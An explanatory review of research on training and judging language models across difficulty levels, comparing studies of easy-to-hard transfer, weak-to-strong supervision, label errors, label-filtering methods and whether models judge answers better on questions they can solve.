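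Models and people often find different questions hard. The number of reasoning steps correlated with the model-based difficulty ranking at 0.49 on GSM8K, but at −0.08 on MATH, a set of competition problems. One third-grade question asks what happens to a rolling ball when a force pushes it in the direction it is already moving. It was in the hardest tenth of ARC, and both Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B got it wrong. An adult with no scientific training could probably mark an answer to it.

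Kordi and colleagues fine-tuned seven models of 1 to 14 billion parameters on one difficulty group at a time and tested them on the other nine. Transfer was usually strongest between neighbouring groups and weakened as the gap in difficulty grew, sometimes until the model did worse than before fine-tuning. After training on the easiest tenth of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model did well on nearby groups, but its results worsened quickly from about the middle of the range. Training on hard questions didn't reliably help on easy ones either. The pattern varied between question sets. On GSM8K, Qwen models improved moderately across difficulty levels, while Llama models mostly did not.

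### Why the two results differ

Much of the disagreement may come from how the researchers sorted questions by difficulty. If an experimenter labeled questions easy or hard by tossing a coin, the two sets would be equally difficult on average. Training on either would work equally well, so easy-to-hard training would appear to recover about 100% of the gap. A measure that is only weakly related to what models find hard also makes the recovery look larger. Kordi and colleagues offer this as one reason earlier studies may have overestimated transfer.

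However, human difficulty is what matters to a supervisor deciding which questions people can label. If many of the questions that people find easy are hard for models, then training on them covers a wide range of difficulty for the model and should transfer well. Both results can then be right. But the supervisor's success would depend on questions that are easy for people and hard for models, and there may be fewer of these as models improve.

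The studies also measured different things. Hase and colleagues mostly started from models without instruction training, which had a lot to gain from a few examples. Llama-2-70B's accuracy on all of GSM8K rose from 5% to 56% with eight random examples. Kordi and colleagues started from models already trained to follow instructions and counted only improvements over that starting point. On ARC, fine-tuning on any group brought almost no improvement, so there was little that could transfer to other groups.

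Some of the losses may come from the fine-tuning itself. On MATH, training on the solutions supplied with the problems made every model worse, so the researchers replaced them with correct solutions that models had written. Many of the groups were also small, with about 117 questions in each ARC group and 76 in each group of MuSR, a set of long mystery stories. Single results from these groups are unreliable, but the general pattern appeared in several models and question sets.

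### Chess puzzles

Burns and colleagues studied weak-to-strong training, in which a weaker model supplies the labels. In an appendix, they also trained on easy examples with correct labels. One test used chess puzzles from a website that rates puzzles and players on the same Elo scale, treating each attempt as a game between the two. Elo ratings follow the same kind of curve as the Rasch model. By the standard formula, a player rated 1,600 has about a 9% chance of solving a puzzle rated 2,000. The rating therefore measures performing difficulty for people, although it applies to the whole sequence of moves, while the model had to predict only the first.

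The researchers fine-tuned models from the GPT-4 family on puzzles rated below a cutoff between 800 and 1,300. Even with the lowest cutoff, the models improved overall on the full range of test puzzles, and the improvement often extended to puzzles rated 1,500 or higher. But on puzzles rated 2,000 and above, they did about as well as without fine-tuning, or slightly worse. The gap recovered on these puzzles was therefore about zero when measured against the untrained model, the baseline Hase and colleagues used. This is possibly because solving a hard position takes calculation that models don't practise on easy puzzles, whereas answering a college chemistry question may take only a fact that the model already has.

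Burns and colleagues got mixed results on language tasks too. When they defined a question's difficulty by the smallest model that reliably answered it, adding harder questions to the training set generally raised accuracy, even with the same number of examples and all labels correct. When they instead had GPT-4 rank the questions by difficulty, training on the easiest 30% or 50% worked very well. They cautioned that noise in the ranking, the coin-toss problem again, might explain this second result.

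### A judge trained on easy mathematics

In all these experiments, the performer has to generalize from easy questions to harder ones. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, applied the idea to the judge. They reasoned that if evaluation is easier than generation, a judge trained on easy problems might still work on hard ones and could then help the performer.

The researchers used MATH, a dataset of problems in five difficulty levels. They used the questions and solutions from levels 1 to 3, but only the questions from levels 4 and 5. The judges were reward models that scored each step of a solution, the final answer or both. People labeled the steps in one dataset (PRM800K), and an automatic procedure labeled them in another (Math-Shepherd, which the researchers paired with solutions from the MetaMath dataset).

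Without the judge, the performer did almost as well when fine-tuned only on easier problems as when fine-tuned on all levels. A 7-billion-parameter model solved 19.8% of 500 test problems from all levels after fine-tuning on levels 1 to 3, compared with 20.6% after fine-tuning on all levels. The largest drop from leaving out the harder training problems was from 35.4% to 32.2%, for a 34-billion-parameter model trained on MetaMath.

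Sun and colleagues then used the judge's scores as rewards in reinforcement learning. For the 7-billion-parameter models, the share of problems solved was as follows:

| Training | PRM800K, levels 1–3 | PRM800K, levels 4–5 | MetaMath, levels 1–3 | MetaMath, levels 4–5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on easy problems only | 28.2% | 12.2% | 44.1% | 14.9% |
| Then rewards for correct answers to easy problems | 42.0% | 14.1% | 50.8% | 15.3% |
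| Or rewards on all problems, with the easy-trained judge and answers to easy problems only | 45.4% | 14.9% | 53.8% | 16.0% |
| Or rewards for correct answers to all problems | 42.0% | 10.7% | 50.8% | 13.4% |

The model trained with the judge on MetaMath solved 34.0% of all the test problems, slightly more than the previous best of 33.0%, which came from training on data from every level. But most of the improvement was on easy problems. The accuracies imply that about 262 of the 500 problems were hard, so the model solved seven more hard problems when accuracy rose from 12.2% to 14.9%, and three more when it rose from 14.9% to 16.0%. With each dataset, training with the judge led to two more solved hard problems than rewarding correct answers to easy problems did. Even that difference can't be attributed to the judge's verdicts on hard problems alone, because the researchers added the judge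 and the hard problems at the same time.

In the table's last row, training with correct final answers to the hard problems should have provided the ceiling, but it gave worse results than training without them, so Sun and colleagues did not report the share of the gap recovered. When they used a different training algorithm, adding hard problems marked only by the judge lowered accuracy on hard problems from 16.0% to 10.7%. A judge trained on easy problems therefore doesn't always make it safe to train on hard ones.

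The judge was more useful for selecting answers. In weighted voting, the performer writes many solutions, and each counts as a vote for its final answer, weighted by the judge's score. With weighted voting over 1,024 solutions per problem, the 34-billion-parameter model reached 52.5% on the full test, compared with 46.0% for a simple majority vote among 256 solutions. The advantage of weighted voting was larger on the harder problems.

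### Did the judge transfer better?

Sun and colleagues conclude from this larger advantage that judges transfer to hard problems better than performers do. But a judge can help more on hard problems just because the performer has more room to improve there, as discussed earlier under verifier gain. They also measured only how much the judge helped the performer, not the share of right solutions it accepted and of wrong ones it rejected at each difficulty level.

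Their experiment with programming problems allows a better comparison. They trained performers and judges on introductory problems, and then tested them on those and on harder ones from job interviews and competitions. The judge chose one of 16 programs for each problem. A perfect judge would succeed whenever at least one of the 16 was correct, so its score is the most that selection could achieve:

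| Performer and judge | Level | One program | Chosen by the judge | Perfect judge | Share of possible improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | Introductory | 11.0% | 19.0% | 39.0% | 29% |
| 7 billion parameters | Interview | 1.6% | 5.0% | 9.3% | 44% |
| 34 billion parameters | Introductory | 19.0% | 30.0% | 44.0% | 44% |
| 34 billion parameters | Interview | 5.3% | 10.7% | 18.3% | 42% |

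On these figures, the judges were at least roughly as useful on interview problems as on the introductory problems they were trained for. For competition problems the shares were 50% and 17%, but these shares depend on a handful of programs because there were only 100 such problems.

The performers also transferred to harder problems. When it wrote one program per problem, the larger model solved 6.0% of interview problems after training on introductory ones and 5.0% after training on all levels. So the experiments are good evidence that a judge can remain useful on harder problems, but little evidence that it transfers better than a performer.

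### Later tests of performers

In *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained two Qwen models by reinforcement learning on one of five difficulty levels at a time. Another model assigned the levels. They report that training on hard problems helps with easy ones but not the other way round. Part of their evidence comes from testing the models on their own training problems. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 64% on the hardest level after training on those same problems, and 52% after training on the easiest level, the same as with no training.

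On new problems, this model scored 52.5% after hard training and 50% after easy training, so the difference nearly disappeared. The difference remained large for the 3-billion-parameter model, which solved 22.5% of the hardest new problems without training, 32.5% after easy training and 47.5% after hard training. Easy training therefore recovered 40% of the gap between no training and hard training. All the scores on new problems are multiples of 2.5 points, which suggests about 40 problems per level. Chen and colleagues used this same test to choose which version of each model to keep, so the scores are probably somewhat too high.

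The training method matters too. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) reports that training on small networks of points and lines improved results on larger ones with every method except plain fine-tuning, which Kordi and colleagues used. Reinforcement learning worked best.

Hard examples can even make a model worse. In *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026), a model that handles images and text did worse on unfamiliar data when hard examples made up 13.5% of its fine-tuning set than when the set contained only easy and medium ones. The hard examples changed the model more at each step and so dominated its training. A mixture of difficulties may still be best for other methods. In *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026), a teacher model gave feedback on student models' own answers. Students trained only on grade-school problems, or only on extremely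 hard ones, generally did worse than those trained on a broad mix.

### Later tests of judges

A judge can learn to use a question's difficulty as a clue to whether an answer is right. *Heimdall* (2025), which describes a model trained to check mathematical solutions, warns that a judge may become too ready to accept answers to easy problems and reject answers to hard ones if it is trained on problems for which the researchers could collect only right solutions or only wrong ones. The researchers planned to leave these problems out. A supervisor can't do the same for questions she can't mark, because she doesn't know which of her model's solutions are right.

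Few experiments vary how hard an answer is to check. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025) is a partial exception. Most reward models for mathematics learn from answers that a simple program can mark, and the researchers tested one such model on answers that these programs struggle with. They report that reward models can transfer to these harder answers, but conclude that neither reward models nor rule-based programs are sufficient alone. The answers were hard for a program to check, but not necessarily for a person.

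In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) made judging harder in other ways. Their judge was a small classifier that took a language model's internal activations as input. They trained it on easy examples, which were true and false statements about which of two numbers is larger, and compared it with methods that use no labels.

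In one test, the judge had to say whether political statements were factually correct. The verdicts of the judge trained on easy questions, like those of most other methods, matched the statements' political leaning better than their truth. In another test, the researchers added a note to grade-school maths problems that a character agreed with one of two solutions. Most methods lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy, although the maths was no harder.

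The easy-trained judge did better at recognising malicious computer commands. With a 70-billion-parameter model, it scored a safe sequence of commands higher than a malicious one 87% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With an 8-billion-parameter model, it did so 67% of the time.

The researchers also mixed maths solutions with political value judgements that have no objectively correct answer. A good judge would give clear verdicts on the maths and stay near the middle of its scale on the value judgements. Every method that lacked labels for the target questions, including the judge trained on easy questions, was about as decisive on the value judgements as on the maths. Canavan and colleagues acknowledge that this mixture is unrealistic. But they could detect the overconfidence only because they knew which statements had no correct answer. A supervisor who relies on such a judge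 for questions she can't assess may not know which ones have no correct answer.

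## Varying task difficulty and label errors separately

A supervisor's hard examples are usually more difficult for the model than her easy ones and more often mislabelled. Hase and colleagues changed both task difficulty and the rate of label errors at once in their mislabelling experiment. To measure the effect of each, an experimenter has to vary one while holding the other constant.

### A small model as the supervisor

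Researchers usually imitate a supervisor who judges badly with a method from Burns and colleagues, who replaced the supervisor with a small language model. They fine-tuned the small model on correct labels for half of a dataset and had it label the other half. They then trained a larger model, the student, on these labels, including the errors. The largest model they used had taken about ten million times as much computation to train as the smallest.

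On 22 yes-or-no language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when it learned from a model at roughly the level of GPT-2. On chess puzzles, students recovered almost nothing from the smallest supervisors, but could recover more than 40% when supervisor and student were close in size. When predicting which of two chatbot replies people preferred, students usually recovered only about 10%.

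The students nearly always did better than their supervisors. Burns and colleagues suggest that a strong model already has most of the relevant knowledge, so the labels only have to draw it out. But the students also picked up their supervisors' mistakes. When the student was much larger than the supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the data. The researchers reduced this problem by also rewarding the student for confidence in its own predictions, even those that contradicted the labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median share of the gap recovered on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%.

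A weak label can come from poor judging or poor performing. In many of the language tasks, the small model judged one proposed answer to each question. In chess, it had to find the move itself, so its errors reflect how hard the puzzles are to solve, and we can learn little from them about how hard it is to assess a proposed move.

In both cases the errors tend to fall on the questions that the small model finds hard. Suppose a supervisor labels 50 easy questions with 5% errors and 50 hard ones with 40% errors. Leaving out the hard questions cuts the overall error rate from 22.5% to 5%, but it also removes all the practice on hard questions. Using a worse supervisor would add errors, probably mostly on the hard questions. Neither change isolates the effect of label errors. Nor does the test in which Burns and colleagues added harder questions with correct labels, because it had no label errors.

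### Whole problems and their parts

He, Yin and Peng (2024), in *Guiding Through Complexity*, varied task difficulty and label errors independently in mathematics. They collected hard problems with worked solutions, mostly from school competitions and university entrance exams. GPT-4o-mini then split each problem into two or three easier subtasks, using steps from the original solution. For example, one problem is to find the values of *m* for which the equation x² + (m − 1)x + 1 = 0 has a solution between 0 and 2. Its two subtasks are to find the values of *m* for which the equation has any real solution, and those for which the left-hand side is at least zero when x is 2. Because the subtasks come from the hard problems, all the mathematics in the easy training set also appears in the hard set.

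GPT-4o-mini also removed subtasks that lacked necessary information, took fewer than three steps or closely resembled the original problem. After further filtering, 42,274 hard problems and 67,328 subtasks remained. In a small sample, solutions averaged about 13 steps for the hard problems and about six for the subtasks.

Each item needed one correct and one incorrect solution. The researchers sampled three solutions per item from a language model, compared the final answers with the answer key, and dropped the item if all three were right. They then varied the error rate from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points by replacing correct solutions with incorrect ones, once for the hard problems and once for the subtasks. The student was Llama-3-8B, which they had first trained on about 164,000 easier problems. They tested it on five sets of hard problems, the largest containing 500 problems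 from MATH.

Students trained on the hard problems did better on all five tests. Those trained on hard problems with 90% wrong answers outscored those trained on subtasks with 10% wrong answers by about 11 percentage points on MATH, and by 16.9 points on 118 questions from the Chinese university entrance exam. On several tests they even outscored students trained on subtasks with no wrong answers.

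The error rate had surprisingly little effect. Between error rates of 0% and 100%, accuracy on MATH varied by 4.6 points for students trained on hard problems and 9.4 points for those trained on subtasks. Accuracy also didn't fall steadily as errors increased. Students trained on hard problems scored 47.4% when 20% of the answers were wrong, 47.8% when half were wrong and 44.8% when 90% were wrong. Taken at face value, this means a supervisor should label hard problems even if she gets nine out of ten wrong.

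### Wrong answers with mostly sound steps

The explanation from He and colleagues depends on what a wrong solution looks like. An outcome error is a wrong final answer. A step error is a step that is illogical or unrelated to the steps before it, which excludes steps that merely carry forward a wrong number from an earlier mistake. A solution with one mistake in its second line and eleven lines that follow logically from it therefore has an outcome error but a low rate of step errors.

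By this standard, most of the working in the wrong solutions was sound. The researchers read 60 of them and found errors in 11.7% of the steps. They then had four other models solve the same hard problems. These models got the final answer wrong about as often as in the original training sets with 80% or 90% errors, but they made many more mistakes on the way:

| Source of the solutions | Wrong final answers | Wrong steps, in 60 wrong solutions |
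|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (original set) | 80% or 90%, as chosen | 11.7% |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 81.7% | 30.2% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 88.5% | 34.7% |
| Command-R, August 2024 | 87.7% | 40.0% |
| Command-R, March 2024 | 91.3% | 62.6% |

The student that learned from the August version of Command-R scored 32.8% on MATH, 12 points lower than the student that learned from the original set with 90% wrong answers. He and colleagues report in their abstract that step errors can make a difference of 30 points on MATH. About 82% of Llama's solutions were wrong, and they were worse training material than the original set with every answer wrong. With solutions from the March version of Command-R, training on hard problems gave worse results than training on subtasks on four of the five tests. The advantage of hard problems therefore depends on the quality of the steps in their solutions.

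The evidence suggests that step errors are the cause, but the source of the solutions changed along with the step errors. Command-R's solutions may also be vaguer or laid out differently, for example. As a cleaner test, the researchers propose inserting faulty steps into solutions from a single model.

A correct final answer doesn't guarantee sound steps either. For the equation above, He and colleagues print as correct a solution that wrongly requires the left-hand side to be at least zero when x is 2. If *m* is −5, the left-hand side is −7 there, yet the equation has a root near 0.17. The printed solution still ends with the right range for *m*, so a check of the final answer would pass it.

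### Testing the advice to label hard problems

A supervisor who gets nine out of ten hard problems wrong is unlikely to write solutions like these. In describing their method, He and colleagues say that GPT-4o wrote the wrong solutions to the hard problems and the smaller GPT-4o-mini wrote those to the subtasks. Elsewhere they attribute the hard ones to GPT-4o-mini as well. Both models were far better at mathematics than the 8-billion-parameter student. The student was therefore learning from solutions in which a stronger model had made a mistake somewhere, which is nearly the reverse of weak-to-strong training. If two different models did write the wrong solutions, the hard problems and subtasks differed in teacher as well as difficulty.

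Some of the solutions meant to be wrong were actually correct. The researchers manually checked 60 supposedly wrong solutions to hard problems, and six failed their criteria. Most of the failures in such checks had correct working and a correct answer. If the whole set was similar, a nominal error rate of 90% was really a little over 80%.

Step errors don't fully explain why the hard problems gave better results. He and colleagues point out that wrong solutions had about 1.4 faulty steps out of 13 for hard problems and 1.1 out of six for subtasks. If both sets have the same share of wrong answers, the subtasks therefore have nearly twice the share of faulty steps. But in the most striking comparison, 90% of answers were wrong in the hard set and only 10% in the subtask set. By the same averages, about 9% of all steps were faulty in the hard set and about 2% in the subtask set, yet the hard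 set still gave better results.

The amount of sound material may be part of the reason, since these averages imply roughly 500,000 sound steps in the hard set and 390,000 in the subtask set. The hard problems also gave practice in joining the parts of a solution, which the tests required but the subtasks left out. The experiment doesn't separate these two explanations.

Adding the subtasks to the hard problems made little difference. When 50% of the answers in the hard set and 10% of those in the subtasks were wrong, accuracy on MATH rose from 47.8% to 48.6%, or four more problems out of 500. Adding reworded copies of the hard problems instead raised accuracy to 48.4%.

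### Why clean easy data won on MMLU

Hase and colleagues had found the opposite on MMLU, where easy questions with cleaner labels were the better training data. The two results are compatible because an MMLU label is only the choice of one option, so a student can learn nothing useful from a wrong one except the format. In the mathematics experiment, a typical wrong solution still contains about a dozen sound steps for the student to copy.

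The easy data also differed. In the MMLU experiment, Hase and colleagues trained on complete questions in the same format as the test. He and colleagues trained on fragments of problems and tested on whole ones, so their easy data was less like the test.

If this explanation is right, hard problems with 90% wrong answers should lose most of their advantage when the student sees only the final answers. A supervisor deciding whether to label hard questions therefore needs to know both her error rate and how much of a typical faulty label is still correct.

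### Learning which labels to trust

Another approach is to label everything and then try to keep only the labels that are right. Burns and colleagues tried a simple version, training the student only on the 5% to 20% of examples in each class that the small model was most confident about. This helped when the labels were very poor, around 60% accurate on yes-or-no questions, but stopped helping once their accuracy reached about 70% to 80%.

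Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, had more success with a small neural network that uses the weak model's internal activations at the end of an answer to estimate the probability that the answer is right. The network learns from questions with known answers, then scores the weak model's answers to new questions of the same type. The student trains only on the highest-scoring answers.

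The researchers tested the filter with weak models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters and students of up to 14 billion. The ranges below cover the different pairs of models in their main experiments:

| Task | Data for training the filter | Gap recovered without the filter | Gap recovered with the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice knowledge questions | MMLU | 12–91% | 93–114% |
| Competition mathematics | MATH | 73–85% | 89–93% |
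| Chess puzzles | Other chess puzzles | 70–96% | 76–110% |

The clearest success was on the knowledge questions. A 13-billion-parameter student scored 73.8% without training, 74.7% after training on a random selection of weak labels, and 80.9% after training on the filtered ones, close to the 81.2% it reached with correct labels. The weak model that supplied the labels scored only 43.1%.

The percentages of the gap recovered are measured from the untrained student's score, so they aren't comparable with those of Burns and colleagues. In chess that score was 0%, because untrained models often failed to write down a valid move. Much of the recovery in chess may therefore come from practice at the format. Even without the filter, training on labels from a weak model that solved 6.9% of the test puzzles recovered between 71% and 96% of the gap.

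The researchers measured the ceiling by training on as many correctly labelled examples as the filter kept. For the knowledge questions and the mathematics, they used the answer key to help set this number, and they never set it higher than the number of questions the weak model had answered correctly. A developer with correct labels for every question could train on more examples and might reach a higher ceiling.

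The filter also removes most hard questions. The version for a 1.7-billion-parameter weak model, applied to 2,749 competition problems, kept 239 of the 335 easiest and 14 of the 890 hardest. About 80% of the easiest problems it kept had correct answers, compared with three of the 14 hard ones. A supervisor who wants reliable labels for hard problems would get very few from this filter.

### Easier puzzles or cleaner labels?

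Filtering makes a training set both easier and more accurate, so either change could explain the gains. Uzunoğlu and colleagues used chess puzzles to separate them, because each puzzle has a difficulty rating. They drew a new set of puzzles at random within each band of ratings, so that its difficulty matched the filtered set. By their account, the share of correct labels in this new set stayed about as low as in the unfiltered data. In another test they kept the filtered puzzles but replaced the weak model's moves with the official solutions. Students of four sizes solved the following shares of the test puzzles:

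| Puzzles | Labels | 1.7 billion | 4 billion | 8 billion | 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | Weak model's | 22.1% | 27.0% | 33.7% | 38.1% |
| Unfiltered, matched in difficulty to the filtered set | Weak model's | 24.8% | 29.7% | 32.7% | 35.9% |
| Filtered | Weak model's, about 95% correct | 25.4% | 35.4% | 38.0% | 44.1% |
| Unfiltered | Official solutions | 23.0% | 36.3% | 37.0% | 39.9% |
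| Filtered | Official solutions | 24.8% | 35.3% | 36.2% | 43.6% |

Easier puzzles account for 2.7 of the 3.3 points that filtering adds for the smallest student, and 2.7 of the 8.4 points for the 4-billion-parameter student. The two largest students did slightly worse on the easier matched set than on the unfiltered one, so difficulty can't explain why filtering helped them. These results may slightly overstate the effect of difficulty, because if the weak model solves easier puzzles more often, the matched set also had somewhat cleaner labels than the unfiltered one.

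Cleaner labels don't fully explain the filter's effect either. When all the puzzles had official solutions, the largest student scored 3.7 points higher after training on the filtered puzzles than on the unfiltered ones, while the 4- and 8-billion-parameter students scored about a point lower. Correcting all the labels on unfiltered puzzles added 9.3 points for the 4-billion-parameter student but only 1.8 for the largest. Differences of a point or two may be noise, but the filter seems to select something useful to the largest student beyond correct labels and low ratings. Uzunoğlu and colleagues found that the filtered examples pull a student in more consistent directions during training, but they did not establish why.

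Replacing the weak model's moves with the official solutions changed fewer than 5% of the labels in the filtered set and slightly lowered every score. The researchers checked the supposedly wrong moves with a chess engine and found that many were stronger than the official solution, so some of the measured label errors were errors in the ground truth.

The filter also needs correct labels for similar tasks. A version trained on chess and applied to multiple-choice questions ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one about 56% of the time, close to guessing. The version trained on MMLU did so 92% of the time.

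Without correct labels, a supervisor might rely on agreement among several weak judges, but low agreement can reflect difficulty as well as error. In *DC-W2S*, Chan, Hajiramezanali and colleagues (2026) had models judge each step of another model's reasoning about how disrupting one gene affects others. They then trained a new judge on these verdicts. Training on only the roughly 62% of verdicts with the highest agreement, both on the step itself and on similar steps, worked nearly as well as training on all of them. They expected the steps with the least agreement to do harm, but adding them sometimes helped. They suggest that a minority of these steps were hard rather than wrong, but they had no expert verdicts on the steps and so couldn't check this directly.

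### When the error rate is the same but the errors differ

These experiments show that task difficulty and label errors can vary independently, and that the effect of each depends on the student and on what the labels contain. But models made most of the errors, and the experimenters controlled how many there were. Burns and colleagues tested how much the type of error matters by keeping the error rate the same and changing which labels were wrong. When they mislabelled questions at random, the mistakes had no pattern for the student to learn, and with enough data it became much more accurate than its labels. When they mislabelled the longest questions, the student quickly learned to repeat the errors.

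The most extreme version added the weak model's verdict to every question, in the form "I think this is incorrect. What do you think?" The student could match the weak model's labels perfectly by copying these verdicts. It recovered almost none of the gap, compared with about 20% on the original tasks. Rewarding the student for confidence raised recovery to about 80% on the original tasks, but only to about 5% here.

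Human errors may be more like learnable errors than random ones. Language models learn from huge amounts of human writing, and Burns and colleagues expect future models to be very good at predicting what people will think and say. A student model with that ability could learn what its supervisor would approve of, including the supervisor's mistakes. Burns and colleagues warn that their own results may be too optimistic because their students were not especially good at imitating smaller models.

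The experiments also leave out most of the work of judging. He and colleagues used an answer key to find wrong solutions and then chose how many to include, so nobody had to decide whether a solution looked right. A solution with one wrong step among a dozen correct ones is probably harder for a person to reject than one with mostly wrong steps, but it seems to do less harm in training. If so, the mistakes supervisors miss most often in mathematics may not be the most damaging. Testing this would require experimenters to collect labels from people with limited time or expertise. Burns and colleagues, for example, suggested having third-graders label the training data.

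## One model solving and judging the same questions

Developers who need a model to judge answers often pick the one that scores best on the questions. This makes sense if solving and judging take the same ability, because a model would then judge answers well on exactly the questions it can solve. Researchers can test this by giving a model each question twice, once to answer and once with someone else's answer to grade.

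### Eleven judges and three performers

*Do Before You Judge* (Lin, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models as both solvers and judges on 21 tasks. Fourteen of the tasks were subjects in MMLU-Pro, three were sets of grade-school word problems, and four involved predicting which of two chatbot replies people preferred. The researchers drew 100 questions from each task and had three weaker models answer them. The judges, who were told to solve each question themselves first, then marked every answer as correct or incorrect.

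On the mathematics and knowledge questions, models that solved more also judged better. Each model seemed to judge far better on the questions it had solved. As a judge on MMLU-Pro, Llama 3.1 405B scored 89% on those questions and 33% on the rest.

These are F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of accepted answers that are right) with the true positive rate:

F1 = 2 × precision × true positive rate / (precision + true positive rate)

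An F1 score, like plain agreement with the ground truth, can be high even for a judge that accepts every answer. If 80% of the answers are right, such a judge has a precision of 80% and a true positive rate of 100%, so its F1 score is 89%. If only 20% are right, its F1 score is 33%. Other models tend to be able to solve the same questions as the judge, so the answers to those questions are more often right. That alone may give the judge a higher F1 score on them.

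To check this, Lin and colleagues split the verdicts by whether the answer was right. The judges were more accurate on right answers than on wrong ones, whether or not they had solved the question. On wrong answers to MMLU-Pro questions they had solved, even strong judges such as Llama 3.1 405B scored only about 60%. All 11 judges were too lenient. On MMLU-Pro, the share of answers they called correct was 11 to 22 percentage points higher than the share that were correct.

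### Removing the effect of the answer

Lin and colleagues then used partial correlation, which estimates how closely two things vary together after allowing for a third. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and zero means no linear relationship. For each question, let S be 1 if the judge solved it, V be 1 if its verdict was right, and A be 1 if the answer it judged was right. Otherwise each is 0. Then

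partial correlation of S and V = (r_SV − r_SA × r_VA) / √((1 − r_SA²) × (1 − r_VA²))

where r_SV is the ordinary correlation between S and V, and so on.

Suppose a judge accepts nine answers out of ten, whatever they contain. It sees 100 right answers and 100 wrong ones, and it can solve more of the questions that the performer got right:

| Answer judged | Questions | Judge solved the question | Verdict was right | Both |
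|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 100 | 90 | 90 | 81 |
| Wrong | 100 | 50 | 10 | 5 |
| All | 200 | 140 | 100 | 86 |

The judge's verdicts don't depend on its solutions, yet they are right on 86 of the 140 questions it solved (61%) and 14 of the 60 it didn't (23%). This gap could be mistaken for evidence that solving helps the judge a lot.

For yes-or-no quantities, the correlation is the share of cases in which both are 1, minus the product of their separate shares *p* and *q*, divided by √(p(1 − p) × q(1 − q)). So

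r_SV = (0.43 − 0.70 × 0.50) / √(0.70 × 0.30 × 0.50 × 0.50) = 0.35

Calculated the same way, r_SA is 0.44 and r_VA is 0.80. The numerator of the partial correlation is then 0.35 − 0.44 × 0.80, which is zero apart from rounding. The apparent benefit of solving therefore disappears once we control for whether the answer was right.

For the real judges, a small relationship remained. Lin and colleagues report 33 partial correlations in their main results, one for each of 11 judges on each of three question sets. Of these, 25 were below 0.3 and none was above 0.5. On one set, the judges "solved" a question by saying which of two chatbot replies people preferred, which is itself a judgement. MMLU-Pro is a better test because it had 1,400 questions with known answers, and the judges got many of them wrong. All 11 correlations on MMLU-Pro were between 0.13 and 0.29.

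### Choosing between two answers

Another way to deal with lenient judges is to show them a right answer and a wrong one together and ask which is better. A judge that likes everything gains nothing from this, and guessing scores 50%. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *S2J*, used this design with 12 models on questions from MMLU-Pro, MATH and GPQA. (They are not the team that trained judges on easy mathematics.)

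The researchers conclude that a model's ability to solve questions limits its ability to judge answers to them. Models that solved about half of the questions chose the better answer in 60% to 64% of pairs, while models that solved more than 80% did so in 79% to 82%. But when the researchers looked at individual questions, they found that models misjudged 14% to 37% of the problems they had solved, depending on the model.

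In one example, the point (4, 7) lies on the graph of y = 3f(2x) + 1, and the task is to find a point on the graph of y = f(x) and add its coordinates. Substituting x = 4 gives 7 = 3f(8) + 1, so f(8) = 2, the point is (8, 2) and the sum is 10. Qwen2.5-7B solved this correctly. As a judge, it then preferred an answer that halved the 4 to get the point (2, 2) and a sum of 4. It criticised the correct answer for using (8, 2).

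A 37% error rate on solved problems is closer to guessing than to perfection. To see how much solving helps, we also need the error rate on unsolved problems, which follows from the published solving and judging accuracies. The share of pairs judged correctly was:

| Judge | MMLU-Pro, solved | MMLU-Pro, not solved | MATH, solved | MATH, not solved | GPQA, solved | GPQA, not solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
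| Qwen2.5-7B | 66% | 57% | 66% | 68% | 56% | 49% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 76% | 59% | 75% | 68% | 63% | 51% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 83% | 60% | 93% | 94% | 76% | 42% |

On MATH, being able to solve a problem made little difference to how well a model judged answers to it, though the third model failed to solve so few problems that its 94% score on them is unreliable. On GPQA's graduate-level science questions, all three judges did about as well as guessing, or worse, when they couldn't solve the question. Scores may fall below 50% because a judge that reached a wrong answer tends to prefer an answer that repeats the mistake.

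Some of the mismatch is probably due to chance, because the models' output varied between attempts. A model may solve a problem once and then fail when it works through the problem again as a judge.

According to Sun and colleagues, models misjudge problems they have solved because they solve less well while judging. They trained Qwen2.5-7B by reinforcement learning to solve each problem before giving a verdict, splitting the reward equally between the solution and the verdict. The share of solved problems it misjudged fell from 37.3% to 21.1%. Rewarding the verdict alone reduced the share to 30.4%, but rewarding the solution alone raised it to 44.5%. Rewarding the solution therefore helped only when the verdict was also rewarded, which gave the model an incentive to use its solution.

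### Finding the first mistake

A harder kind of judging is to find the first wrong step in a worked solution, or to recognise that there is none. In *Is Mathematical Problem-Solving Expertise in Large Language Models Associated with Assessment Performance?* (2026), Zhang, Fu and Jin tested GPT-4 and GPT-5 on 400 grade-school problems from GSM8K and 400 competition problems from MATH. Human experts had already marked the first error in each solution.

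Both models gave the right verdict much more often on problems they had solved. On MATH, GPT-5 gave the right verdict on 70.5% of the problems it had solved and 24.6% of those it hadn't. On GSM8K the figures were 50.2% and 16.1%. Zhang and colleagues call the association strong and give a 95% confidence interval of 40 to 51 points for the 46-point difference on MATH. This interval is too narrow because they counted three runs on the same 400 problems as 1,200 independent trials.

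The bigger problem is the one Lin and colleagues found. On MATH, GPT-5 correctly judged 87.4% of the solutions without errors but only 7.4% of those with one, much like the invented judge above. These figures could produce the entire 46-point difference even if solving a problem did not help GPT-5 judge solutions to it. For that to happen, nearly four-fifths of the solutions to problems GPT-5 had solved would have to be free of errors, compared with about a fifth of the solutions to problems it had not solved. The real shares may be less extreme, but Zhang and colleagues did not separate solutions with errors from those without when they compared solved and unsolved problems.

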